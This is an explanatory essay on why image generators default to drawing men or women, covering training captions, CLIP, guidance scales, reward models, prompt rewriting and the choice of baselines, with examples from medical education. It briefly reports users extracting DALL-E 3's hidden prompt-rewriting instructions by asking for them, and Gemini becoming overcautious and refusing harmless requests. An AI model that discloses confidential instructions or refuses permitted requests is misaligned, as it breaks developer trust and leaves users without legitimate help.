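Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of web pictures with captions, so outsiders can compare what went in with what comes out. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations. For each job, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named it, and generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts. They then compared how far the two sets were from an even split:

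*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and *T* is the percentage in the training pictures. A positive *A* means the generated pictures are more skewed than the training pictures. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, so *A* is (50 − 10) − (50 − 25) = 15 percentage points. *A* averaged 12.6 points across jobs and prompts.

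Much of this gap came from the way people write captions. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training data but only 30% of the male ones, presumably because a woman in that job seems more notable. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the captions that omit gender, and most of those describe men. Suppose the data contained 80 male and 20 female mechanics. At these rates, about 56 men and 6 women would have captions that omit gender, so a model that matched those proportions would draw men about 90% of the time.

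When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, the average gap fell to 8.7 points. It fell to 4.4 when they also chose the captions that most resembled the prompts. For engineers, the gap disappeared, because women made up 10% of the engineers in training pictures with no gender in the caption, the same share as in the generated pictures.

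This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the model on different captions. The same thing could happen with "person" if people captioning a picture of a woman usually write "woman", but a study of occupations cannot confirm that.

Developers also remove pictures before training, which can change the gender balance of the data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, reports that the company's filters for sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. OpenAI loosened the broad filters for DALL·E 3, partly to reduce the model's bias against drawing women. The card doesn't compare versions of the same model trained with the old and new filters, so it doesn't show what effect the change had.

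### The word "person" in CLIP

An image generator's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text on the web. If CLIP places "person" closer to men than to women, the numbers the generator starts from may already lean male.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP matched photographs of faces best to the label "a photo of a person" or to a label that named a gender. The "person" label was the best match for 26.7% of the men and 15.2% of the women. In a separate comparison with labels for race, it was the best match for 47.9% of white people but at most 5% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino people.

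Wolfe and Caliskan explain the pattern through markedness, a concept from linguistics. English uses the unmarked form "lion" for both the male animal and the species, and adds an ending to make the marked form "lioness". In CLIP, men and white people are more often unmarked, so the general word is enough to describe them. The captions that specify "female mechanic" are marked in the same way.

The racial result has held up better than the gender result. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP matched 33% to 54% of white faces, depending on the photo collection, more closely to "a photo of a person" than to "a photo of a white person". In two of the three collections, the rates for the other racial categories and for both genders were significantly lower.

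This evidence is correlational as an explanation of what generators draw. Wolfe and Caliskan tested how CLIP labels existing photographs, but a generator has a second network that learns which pictures go with the encoder's output. A CLIP-type encoder also isn't enough to produce a male default, since Stable Diffusion XL uses such encoders and still drew mostly women for "a person" in Weinmann and colleagues' portraits.

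### How guidance enlarges a skew

A diffusion model that simply followed its training data would often produce pictures that match the prompt poorly. Developers therefore use guidance, which pushes each picture towards whatever distinguishes the prompt from no prompt at all. At every step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one. The system then exaggerates the difference:

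guided estimate = *e*₀ + *w*(*e*₁ − *e*₀)

Here *e*₀ is the estimate for the empty prompt, *e*₁ is the estimate for the user's prompt and *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 1 the system uses just *e*₁. The usual setting is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for FLUX.2. Higher values give pictures that fit the prompt more closely but vary less.

In the idealised theory, guidance makes an image more or less likely in proportion to

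*p*(image) × *p*(prompt | image)^*w*

The second factor is the probability of the prompt given the image, so raising it to a power favours the images most typical of the prompt. Suppose a model draws men and women equally often for an empty prompt, and draws 60% men for "a person reading" at *w* = 1, the same share as in its data. The odds of a man are 1.5 to 1, and at other settings they become 1.5^*w* to 1. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a real model:

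| Guidance scale | Odds of a man | Male share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 5.4 | 8.9 to 1 | 90% |
| 7.5 | 20.9 to 1 | 95% |

A 60/40 skew in the data can thus become a 90/10 skew in the output. This calculation assumes that every picture of a man fits the prompt equally well, and real systems follow the formula only roughly.

Measured shifts are smaller. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated portraits for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. With FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation's portraits varied by an average of 16 percentage points between scales.

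Higher guidance also strengthened male majorities more often than female ones. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance for 25 of the occupations, using four prompt wordings for each. On FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the majority for 96% of the prompts about mostly male jobs, but for only 40% of those about mostly female jobs.

Their explanation is that the models lean towards women when the prompt is empty. Guidance exaggerates the difference between a prompt's results and that starting point, so it can turn an even split into a male majority. For example, if the empty prompt gave 60% women and "a person reading" gave 50% at *w* = 1, then by the same formula "a person reading" would give 77% men at *w* = 4.

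Kim and colleagues tested this by shifting the numbers that represent the empty prompt towards "male". Before the change, FLUX.2 drifted towards men unless a prompt produced more than about 63% women at low guidance. The change lowered that threshold to 50%, and lowered Stable Diffusion 3's from 61% to 52%. This evidence is causal because the models and the users' prompts stayed the same, but it covers only occupations in open models.

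### Programs that score images

Developers often tune a generator with a reward model, a program that scores images for qualities such as beauty or fit to the prompt. Many reward models learn from people's choices between generated pictures. Developers can use the scores to retrain the generator, filter training data or pick the best of several candidate images. Picking the best candidate can have a large effect. If a generator drew men and women equally often and a reward model always ranked men higher, picking the best of four images would give 94% men, because only one batch in 16 would contain no man.

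Real reward models are less extreme, but some do favour men. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested the effect on three open generators:

1. They took a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", and searched for starting noise that produced a doctor of a chosen gender and race.
2. They adjusted the noise in small steps to raise the reward model's score, while keeping the generator and the prompt the same.
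3. They compared the figure's perceived gender and race before and after.

With the reward model ImageReward, more than 39% of the images that initially showed women ended up showing men, compared with 26% with CLIP. The effect on race was larger. ImageReward changed 76% of non-white figures to white, and HPS, another reward model, changed 89%.

The researchers also had reward models score sets of faces that differed mainly in gender or race. For job prompts, faces tended to score higher when their gender matched the majority in that job. But men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, while women's faces had no similar advantage in mostly male jobs. The gaps were smaller when the pictures included a uniform or a workplace, which suggests that the reward models rely more on gender when a picture has few other clues about the job.

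The first experiment gives causal evidence that raising the score can change a figure's gender. Some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors, because the researchers judged gender with CLIP, which mislabels women more often than men. They changed the starting noise rather than retraining the generator. Retraining on the same scores would probably shift gender in the same direction, but the shift could be larger or smaller.

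### Edits to the prompt

Finally, a skew can enter before the image generator starts, when a language model edits the prompt. In an experiment, Urman and colleagues showed that such edits can add national stereotypes. They compared the edited versions of 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", with and without a named country. Across three commercial systems, the edits for the United States differed least from the edits for no country, which made the US the default, much as men are in CLIP. The experiment did not cover gender, so it shows only that editing can cause this kind of skew.

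### Why opposite defaults at two companies remain unexplained

Balestri found that the same four bare prompts produced 71% men with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and 6% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Any of these stages could have caused the difference, and neither company lets outsiders change them one at a time.

Different systems can also produce the same share of men, so someone who sees only the pictures can't tell them apart. One generator might draw men 6% of the time when the prompt leaves gender open. Another might draw men 60% of the time, but sit behind a language model that adds "woman" to 90% of prompts. The second system also delivers 6% men, because only 10% of prompts reach the generator without a gender and 60% of those produce a man.

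Researchers could rule out some explanations by checking the edited prompts. If few of GPT Image 1.5's edited prompts mentioned a gender, the male default would have to come from a later stage. Researchers would still be unable to see the training data, guidance and reward models.

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose a way for a company to let an auditor examine guidance without handing over the whole system. The company would generate images under agreed settings and give the auditor records of the intermediate steps. The auditor would use these to train a small model that predicts the gender balance at other guidance scales. They demonstrated the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model. For a closed product, it would depend on the company's cooperation.

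Until companies provide such access, explanations of the opposite defaults, such as an overcorrection by Google, are conjecture.

### Ways to correct a default

The simplest correction is for the user to state a gender, and recent models usually comply. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion XL and found that it never drew the wrong gender when the prompt specified one. This works for users who have a preference and notice the problem, but it leaves the default unchanged for everyone else.

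A developer can instead edit the prompt to state a gender. This takes little work because the image generator stays the same, and it can take effect immediately. OpenAI used this method for DALL-E 3. The Decoder reported that users could reveal the system's hidden instructions by asking for them. The instructions told the language model to specify gender and race "in an unbiased way", particularly for subjects with a history of bias, such as professions.

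OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that editing can change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and conflict with what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. Some users also objected to the secrecy. One said in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, that they had discovered the practice by accident, and asked the company to publish it so that customers could decide whether to use the product.

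OpenAI scored several versions of the correction on how well the edited prompts matched its goals for diversity. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the improved ones 64.0. A second round of editing by another language model raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because the second round would have added delay and complexity. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

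Retraining changes the generator, so it also works when nobody edits the prompt. However, a correction may hold only under the conditions in which developers made it. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 debiased with other researchers' methods at a guidance scale of 7.5. When the scale changed, the share of women still varied by 13 points with one version and 19 with the other. Adjusting the guidance as well reduced the variation to 8 and 9 points. Similarly, the debiased model in the automated prompt search looked balanced for ordinary job prompts but not for less familiar ones.

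Steering changes the model's internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates those numbers into features, so that a developer can find and adjust the ones linked to gender. The 2025 study of this method reports that it reduced Stable Diffusion XL's gender skew on neutral prompts by just over 6%, and suggests that it is especially effective on older versions, where the bias may be stronger.

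Finally, the system can ask the user which gender to draw. This would not work for software that generates thousands of pictures with nobody to answer, so the developer still has to choose a default.

### What OpenAI has published about its own models

OpenAI has given two different accounts of DALL-E 3's defaults. In 2023, it wrote that the model's pictures of people tended by default to look "White, female, and youthful". It had seen the same tendency in an early trial with users and changed its prompt editing in response. But in its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that 86% of DALL-E 3's images of individuals showed men.

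The prompts probably explain part of the difference. The 2023 account is based on whatever trial users requested, while the 2025 tests used a fixed set of underspecified prompts, including jobs such as "a doctor". OpenAI also changed its prompt editing between the two. The documents do not separate these effects, so it is unclear from OpenAI's own figures whether the correction reversed the default.

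The addendum compares DALL-E 3 with GPT-4o's image generator:

| Prompts | DALL-E 3: men | DALL-E 3: women | GPT-4o: men | GPT-4o: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 86% | 14% | 79% | 21% |
| Groups | 61% | 35% | 56% | 44% |

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o's images still showed mostly men. It planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, and wanted more prompts to produce more than one gender. Its eventual goal was to adapt the people in underspecified images to the user's location. Even a developer that can reach a chosen distribution still has to decide which one to aim for.

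The company's newer documents do not report whether it succeeded. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, evaluates gender or other demographic representation. Both concentrate on biological risks and on harmful content, such as sexual, violent or political images. OpenAI may still measure representation internally, but outsiders can no longer compare the figures across models.

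### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini noticed that it added diversity to images of people where this was historically inaccurate. Press reports showed a Black man and an Asian woman among its German soldiers of 1943, and a woman as pope. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where this was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August.

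The failure shows why a rule such as "vary the gender if the prompt does not state one" is too simple. Neither "a pope" nor "a doctor" states a gender, but every pope has been a man. A system has to use facts about the subject to decide whether to vary the gender.

OpenAI's 2025 addendum includes a test for this kind of error, with prompts such as "The founding fathers". GPT-4o's images had the expected characteristics 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. But a generator that always drew men would get the founders' gender right too, so developers also need to test prompts like "a doctor" to check that the model has not returned to a male default.

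### Neutral animals, few of them female

Avoiding gender can also leave an imbalance between male and female characters. In a study described by the University of Washington (2026), Imani Finkley, Yuanxi Li and Melanie Walsh asked six language models to continue a story about a talking animal, such as a bear that says it must go to the river. The prompts used seven animals and four settings. Across 23,800 responses, 57% of the animals were neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female.

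The 57% figure alone would understate the bias, because about 95% of the animals with a gender were male. Even cats, the animals most often written as female, were female in only 7% of responses. Neutral wording rarely led to other identities either. The models used "they" for a single animal only twice, while people who completed the same kind of story used it in about 3% of their responses.

Walsh hypothesizes that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have almost erased female characters as a result. The evidence is correlational because the study did not compare the same model with and without such a correction, and most of the models are closed. Olmo 3, however, is open, and it had the most neutral characters (85%) and the fewest male ones (12%), which leaves about 3% female. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing versions of Olmo from different stages of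 training to see whether female characters became rarer as neutral ones became more common.

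## Compared with what is a share of men too high?

A male share of 68% in pictures of hospital chief executives becomes a finding of bias only against a baseline. There are four main candidates:

- Parity means as many men as women, so the baseline is 50%.
- The actual population of the role gives the share of men among real hospital chief executives.
- Deliberate over-representation means showing more people from an under-represented group than really hold the role, which here means more women.
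- Fidelity to a particular case means matching the facts about a specific person or event, such as the person who ran a named hospital in 1998.

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) point out in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* that researchers use different baselines but rarely explain their choice.

### Four posts in hospital leadership

Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, generated 1,200 pictures in October 2024. They asked three models for "a photo of the face of" someone in each of four senior hospital posts, 100 times per post and model. Two reviewers labelled the pictures and disagreed about gender only once. The real shares come from a 2021 publication that covers 4,397 US hospitals. The table shows the share of men:

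| Post | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6.0 | Imagen 3 | US hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100% | 96% | 68% | 73.2% |
| Chief financial officer | 100% | 84% | 42% | 65.2% |
| Chief medical officer | 100% | 91% | 53% | 85.7% |
| Chief nursing officer | 46% | 7% | 38% | 9.4% |

In 100 images of chief executives, Google's Imagen drew 68% men, which is 18 percentage points above parity but 5 points below the real share of 73%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 76%, so Imagen draws too many men by the standard of parity, but its result is compatible with the real share.

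Men made up 46% of the chief nursing officers DALL-E drew. That is close to an even split, but about five times men's share of the job in hospitals.

The baseline also changes which model looks best. Averaged over the four posts, Imagen is closest to parity, at 10 points away, followed by DALL-E at 39 and Midjourney at 41. Midjourney is closest to the share of men in real hospitals, at 12 points away, followed by Imagen at 22 and DALL-E at 28.

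### Parity

Parity as a benchmark needs no data, applies in every country and never goes out of date. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) applies it strictly, counting any statistically significant departure from a 1:1 ratio as gender bias, with 50 images per profession and model.

The main argument for parity is that the request leaves gender open, and a woman can hold the post as well as a man can. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) defend the related principle that nobody should overgeneralise from a group's statistics to an individual. For example, a group can have a low life expectancy without every member dying young. When a question is about individuals, the researchers want a model to choose between groups at random.

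This principle rules out always drawing a man just because most chief executives are men. It does not by itself require 50% men, because picking chief executives at random from real US hospitals would also satisfy it, and 73% of those picks would be men.

The main argument against parity is that an even split can misinform. Someone who saw equal numbers of male and female chief nursing officers would not learn that women hold nine in ten of these posts.

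Researchers also have to check parity role by role, because opposite skews cancel out in a pooled count. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, men made up 47% of the people generated by Runway's Gen-4, the lowest share of the 13 models. But their share was 96% for stereotypically male jobs and 4% for stereotypically female ones, compared with US averages of 81% and 17%.

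### The actual population of a role

Comparing a model with the real workforce can reveal amplification, which the 13-model study measures as

amplification = (*d*ₘ / *d*ₗ − 1) × 100

Here *d*ₘ is the distance between the model's male share and 50%, and *d*ₗ is the same distance for the labour statistics. For stereotypically male jobs, Gen-4's *d*ₘ is 46 points and *d*ₗ is 31, so Gen-4 exaggerates the imbalance by 48%. The figure for stereotypically female jobs is 40%, which gives an average of 44%, the highest in the study.

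Amazon's Nova Canvas scored −59%, because it drew 64% men for the male jobs and 38% for the female ones. It was the closest to parity and the furthest from the labour statistics. These shares are rough, since each is based on about 25 images. The study's author works for the company that makes the testing tool.

The argument for using real proportions is that pictures matching them give an accurate impression of who does a job. The comparison also separates the imbalance a model adds from the imbalance already in society. Gupta and Brown found that the share of women drawn by four versions of Stable Diffusion was, on average, 20 to 46 percentage points below the share in US labour statistics. The shortfall was 26 to 47 points even for fairly balanced jobs such as scientist and cleaner. Women's real share of those jobs is close to half, so the models drew too many men whether the standard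 is parity or the real share.

It can be difficult to decide which population to compare the images with. *BAFIS* compared images from five models with German employment statistics and found no amplification, whereas an earlier study that used US figures did. The difference may come partly from the method, because the researchers could only roughly match their 151 occupations to Germany's broad job sectors. The same images could also fit one country's workforce better than another's.

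Figures for a job can also be outdated or hard to find. The 13-model study used four language models to look up labour statistics, took the median of their answers and still had no US figure for one job.

A more basic objection is that the real share may itself result from unequal opportunities, so a model can match it and still reproduce an unfair imbalance. If a model always drew 73% of hospital chief executives as men, it would keep showing the old imbalance even as hospitals appointed more women.

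### Deliberate over-representation

If a group's real share reflects past exclusion, a developer might choose to show that group more often than it appears in reality. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Denton and colleagues, 2020) proposes ways to account for differences in social power and access when choosing a set.

Supporters of showing more women argue that people judge which careers are open to them partly by whom they see in those careers. Gisselbaek and colleagues cite the phrase "you can't be what you can't see" and want generated images to help create a more equal future. Temporarily showing more women might also draw attention to discrimination.

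This goal does not specify what share of women to show. For hospital chief executives, 40%, 60% and 100% women would all exceed the real share of 27%. Richter and colleagues warn that a viewer who sees ten pictures of chief executives, all of them women, might conclude that the imbalance no longer exists. They also warn that overriding users' expectations could provoke a backlash.

Which group is under-represented also depends on the role. Men are under-represented among chief nursing officers, so a policy of over-representing men could produce DALL-E's 46%. But a general policy of helping under-represented groups is an unlikely explanation, because DALL-E drew no women in 300 pictures of the other three posts. A rule that added women to every role would push pictures of chief nursing officers further from both parity and reality.

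### Fidelity to a particular case

Some prompts refer to people whose gender is known. A picture of a named hospital's chief executive should show that person, even if it doesn't make a larger set of images more balanced. Pictures of historical events raise the same issue, which became widely known in 2024 when Gemini generated inaccurate ones.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested how requests for diversity affect historical accuracy. Wan, Wu and colleagues compiled 756 groups of participants in real events and used Wikipedia to establish which genders or races took part. When they added a statement to DALL-E 3's prompts that people of any gender could belong to such a group, the model's accuracy at showing the right genders fell from 78% to 70%. Accuracy recovered to 79% when a language model first retrieved facts from Wikipedia and added them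 to the prompt. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that a developer can request diversity and still supply the facts that limit it.

Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy and variety conflict when a question has one right answer. With two genders, if a model gives the right answer with probability *a*, its evenness cannot exceed

−*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

Evenness is 1 minus the entropy-based concentration, so a model that is right every time scores 0, and one that is right 90% of the time scores at most 0.47. The proof does not apply to the prompt "a chief executive", because neither a man nor a woman would be a wrong answer.

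Their fairness score shows how much the result can depend on the comparison. A model can score well by drawing an even split, but also by drawing the same mix of people for opposite requests, such as the highest and lowest income. A model that drew only men for both would get the maximum score of 1 because it showed no income stereotype, even though it would have the strongest possible male default.

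Fidelity has the clearest standard of the four, but that standard depends on the accuracy of the record. If historians overlooked the women who took part in an event, an all-male picture could match the sources and still be wrong. Fidelity also provides no standard when the prompt does not refer to a particular case.

### The baseline for "a person"

The prompt "a person" removes most of the disagreement about the baseline because it names no role and no specific person or event. Men make up about half of the world's population, so parity and the actual population give almost the same baseline. Deliberate over-representation and fidelity do not apply, because the first needs a role or field in which a group is under-represented and the second needs a specific person or event.

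*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents a system that lets users choose equal shares, real statistics or their own proportions as the target before generating pictures. The system then divides the pictures between more specific prompts, such as "a doctor with dark skin". No population statistics exist for "a happy person", so the system uses equal shares for that prompt unless the user chooses otherwise. The experiments measured skin tone rather than gender, but the same reasoning applies.

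Nizam and Davis do not claim to know the correct target. They want people to state it openly and then measure the distance from it:

error = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is a group's share of the pictures and *q*ᵢ is its target share. For the same Imagen pictures of chief executives, the error is 0.065 if the target is parity and 0.005 if it is the real share.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, add the model's training data as a possible baseline. They generated 10,000 images of "a photo of a person" with Stable Diffusion XL, and 65% showed men. Men and women were equally common in their sample of 88,714 faces from the training data. The share of men is therefore too high compared with parity, the world's population and the training sample. This leaves a critic little reason to dispute the baseline, though they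 could still question the prompt's wording, since the same model generated mostly women in the portrait study by Weinmann and colleagues.

### What users consider appropriate

Richter and colleagues asked 719 people in the United States which proportions they found appropriate. The sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated 15 statistics. Six were the share of men or women among chief executives, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (apparently meaning kindergarten teachers), thieves and terrorists, and the other nine disguised the study's purpose.

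Each participant then judged one of the six categories. They saw 11 AI-generated images of ten people, with zero to ten women in each, and indicated which they considered appropriate.

In every category, participants on average preferred a majority of the gender they thought was more common. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the preferred and believed shares did not differ significantly. For chief executives, nurses and terrorists, participants preferred a somewhat more even split than they believed existed. For example, they thought that 80% of chief executives were men but preferred about 66%.

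Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes. Whether a category was morally good or bad made no clear difference either.

Individual answers varied more than the averages suggest. Only 26% of participants chose exactly the share they had estimated, while 5% chose parity despite believing one gender was more common. Another 12% wanted the less common gender to be the majority, and 14% wanted only the typical gender, although they knew the category was mixed. The 26% probably understates how many wanted to match their estimate, because participants had to remember one of 15 earlier estimates and many missed it by only one person in ten. But asking for the estimates first may have raised the figure by encouraging some people to think about accuracy.

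Votes in *BAFIS* also only partly favored an even split between men and women. In 459 comparisons, visitors to its website voted on which of two models' pictures were less biased. DALL-E 3, which had the most even gender split, ranked first overall, but Midjourney ranked first for English prompts even though it drew mostly men. Visitors were judging ethnicity as well as gender, so the votes do not measure their views on gender alone.

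Richter and colleagues caution that users' preferences do not settle what is ethical. A developer may put an ideal ahead of what users want, but should then say so. The researchers asked people about AI-generated images in general, and people might answer differently if they knew where a picture would appear.

Any errors in people's beliefs also affect the preferences they base on them. Participants estimated that 80% of chief executives are men, which is lower than the roughly 90% at Fortune 500 companies, although they may have been thinking of smaller firms too.

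Generated images can change such beliefs. AlDahoul and colleagues showed people six pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors and then asked them to estimate the percentage of men in that profession in the US. People who saw six men gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures, and those who saw three men and three women gave lower estimates. It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist.

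Together, the two experiments suggest a possible loop, in which pictures of men raise people's estimates and the higher estimates make mostly male pictures seem appropriate. Neither study tested the whole loop. AlDahoul and colleagues asked for estimates right after showing the pictures, so the effect may not last.

### One image and a set of images

The share of men in a portrait of one person is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the figure looks like a man or a woman. Parity, real proportions and over-representation therefore apply only to sets of such portraits. Richter and colleagues could show different proportions in one image because each image contained ten people.

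A user who receives four images of male chief executives cannot tell from them whether the model exaggerates the real imbalance. Even a model that matched the share of men among US hospital chief executives would draw only men in about 29% of sets of four.

Fidelity applies to each image separately. If a man runs a hospital and a picture shows a woman as its chief executive, nineteen accurate pictures of other executives do not correct the error.

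A set of pictures can be skewed even if every picture in it is accurate. An editor could choose twenty real hospitals run by men and illustrate each with a faithful portrait of its chief executive. The set would still suggest that all hospital chief executives are men.

The relevant set of pictures depends on who is using them. A developer can count everything a model produces, while a publisher can count only the pictures in its own books or campaigns. Someone who needs one picture of a specific event has no set to balance, so that picture has to be right on its own.

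## What does a male default mean in teaching materials?

Teachers rarely use just one picture. A medical student may see one surgeon on a lecture slide, another in a textbook and a third in an online exercise. Each picture serves as an example of a typical surgeon rather than a portrait of a particular person, and learners form their idea of what is typical from the examples they see over months and years. A check for a male default should therefore cover everything a course shows them. *Differences in the Portrayal of Female and Male Scientists* (2025), a study of college chemistry textbooks, points out that teachers plan courses from textbooks and students revise from them. A textbook can therefore reinforce a discipline's expectations many times, even if nobody reads it from cover to cover.

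A picture of someone at work can influence who seems to belong in that job. A picture of a body or a patient is part of the subject matter, so it also has to be accurate.

Learners can still imagine people when the slides show none. Henri, Coates and Hubbard (2023), in *I am a scientist*, asked 161 bioscience students at a UK university to describe the author of a made-up reference, "Lee, M. (2019)". More than half assumed the author was a man. They also cite research in which children drew more male scientists as they grew older. When Shakil, Siddiqui and Rutherford (2025) reconstructed people's mental image of a scientist, raters saw it as mostly white and male. Generated pictures of men would therefore confirm an assumption many learners already hold.

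### Doctors and hospital staff

Hartley and Fisher (2025) write in *Seeing Is Believing* that image generators appeal to medical educators because they are quick, make pictures to order and avoid copyright problems. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they generated 1,200 images with two free tools, DeepAI and Microsoft Designer, which used DALL-E 3. Each prompt asked for the face of a doctor in one of 30 specialties. Both researchers labelled every image and set aside 25 they could not classify, including some masked faces and heads drawn as skull X-rays.

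Men made up 82% of the doctors in the images, but only 47% of the doctors NHS England recruited into training for those specialties from 2021 to 2023. Neither tool produced any images of female general practitioners, orthopaedic surgeons or urologists. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even tools that produced women one time in ten would have less than a 2% chance of producing none in 40 images, the average number per specialty. A stereotype of surgeons as men might explain the result for orthopaedics and urology. General practice has no obvious stereotype of this kind, so a broader male default may also have played a part.

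The comparison is with trainees, but a request for "a urologist" could also mean a senior doctor. If men are more common among senior doctors, a comparison with the whole profession would show a smaller gap. Trainees are still a sensible baseline for teaching, because today's students will soon join them.

In five specialties, DeepAI over-represented women relative to the recruitment figures. Hartley and Fisher name dermatology, plastic surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology as fields in which women were over-represented, and they are also concerned about the lack of male obstetricians. They noticed, but did not measure, that the women tended to have make-up, jewellery and prominent eyes and lips, especially the dermatologists and plastic surgeons. A slide set with the right number of women could therefore still suggest that looks matter more for female doctors than for male ones.

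Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, examined rank as well as specialty. In July and August 2025, they generated 4,400 images of staff in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care. Each of four models drew 100 pictures of one person and ten pictures of ten people for each of ten roles. In the pictures of one person, the average male share ranged from 56% for Midjourney to 89% for DALL-E 3, with an overall average of about 68%. The table shows the male share for six of the roles:

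| Role | DALL-E 3 | Gemini | Leonardo AI | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia technician | 86% | 61% | 5% | 18% |
| Anaesthesia resident | 80% | 64% | 68% | 33% |
| Intensive care fellow | 96% | 99% | 60% | 63% |
| Intensive care specialist | 76% | 65% | 9% | 82% |
| Head of anaesthesia | 98% | 61% | 89% | 44% |
| Head of intensive care | 92% | 53% | 62% | 92% |

In Beldagli and colleagues' study, the three types of department head were 73% to 79% male, averaged over the four models. That is more than anaesthesia residents, at 61%, but no more than intensive care fellows, who are still in training and were about 80% male. These figures support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that men were most common in leadership positions. The job title may have contributed to the high figure for fellows, since "fellow" is also an everyday word for a man, but the study did not test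 this.

The choice of tool could reverse the gender balance students see. Women made up 91% of the intensive care specialists in Leonardo's images, while men made up 82% in Midjourney's. Asking for ten people in one picture produced a more even mix with some models. Midjourney's groups were almost evenly split, but Gemini's were still 64% male. The researchers compared the models only with one another, so the study does not show how far any model's images differ from real hospital staffing.

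### The male body as the standard

A drawing of a man's chest can accurately show where the lungs are, but there is a problem when nearly every chest in a course is a man's. This problem is older than image generators. *A visual analysis of gender bias in contemporary anatomy textbooks* (Parker, Larkin and Cockburn, 2017) examined 6,044 images with an identifiable sex or gender from 17 major textbooks, published from 2008 to 2013 and used by Australian medical schools. Most of the images showed male bodies, except in the sections on sex-specific anatomy.

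*The representation and production of visual gender bias in anatomy images* (Parker, 2016), the thesis behind the article, gives percentages from a slightly different total of 6,004 images. Women appeared in 36% of all the images but in 57% of the sex-specific ones. So the books showed women mainly where their bodies differ from men's, which makes the male body look like the standard human body and the female body like a variation on it.

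The male majority in anatomy textbook images has shrunk slowly. Two studies from the 1990s that Parker reviews both found that 68% of gendered images were male. In *Anatomy's missing faces*, which covers 11 atlases and textbooks from 2015 to 2020, the figure was 61.6%. These studies counted pictures in books, so they do not show what an image generator would draw if a lecturer asked for "the human muscles".

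Equal numbers of men and women are the natural baseline for images of general anatomy, as they are for images of "a person". A male standard can also hide medical differences between the sexes. *Representation of Women and Women's Health in Australian Medical School Course Outlines* (2024) found that clinical textbooks mostly described symptoms, tests and treatments as if they were the same for both sexes, and called this assumption fundamentally flawed. Correcting only a course's pictures would leave that problem in the text.

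Teachers and students may not notice the pattern without help. *Medical students and professional anatomists do not perceive gender bias* takes its title from the result of a questionnaire given to 435 medical students in Cardiff and Paris and to 208 anatomists.

### Patients of the wrong sex

Pictures of patients can be inaccurate even when the overall numbers of men and women look right. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) used Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney to generate 9,060 images of patients, covering 29 diseases. Two of twelve raters labelled each image, and they agreed almost perfectly about sex (kappa = 0.96).

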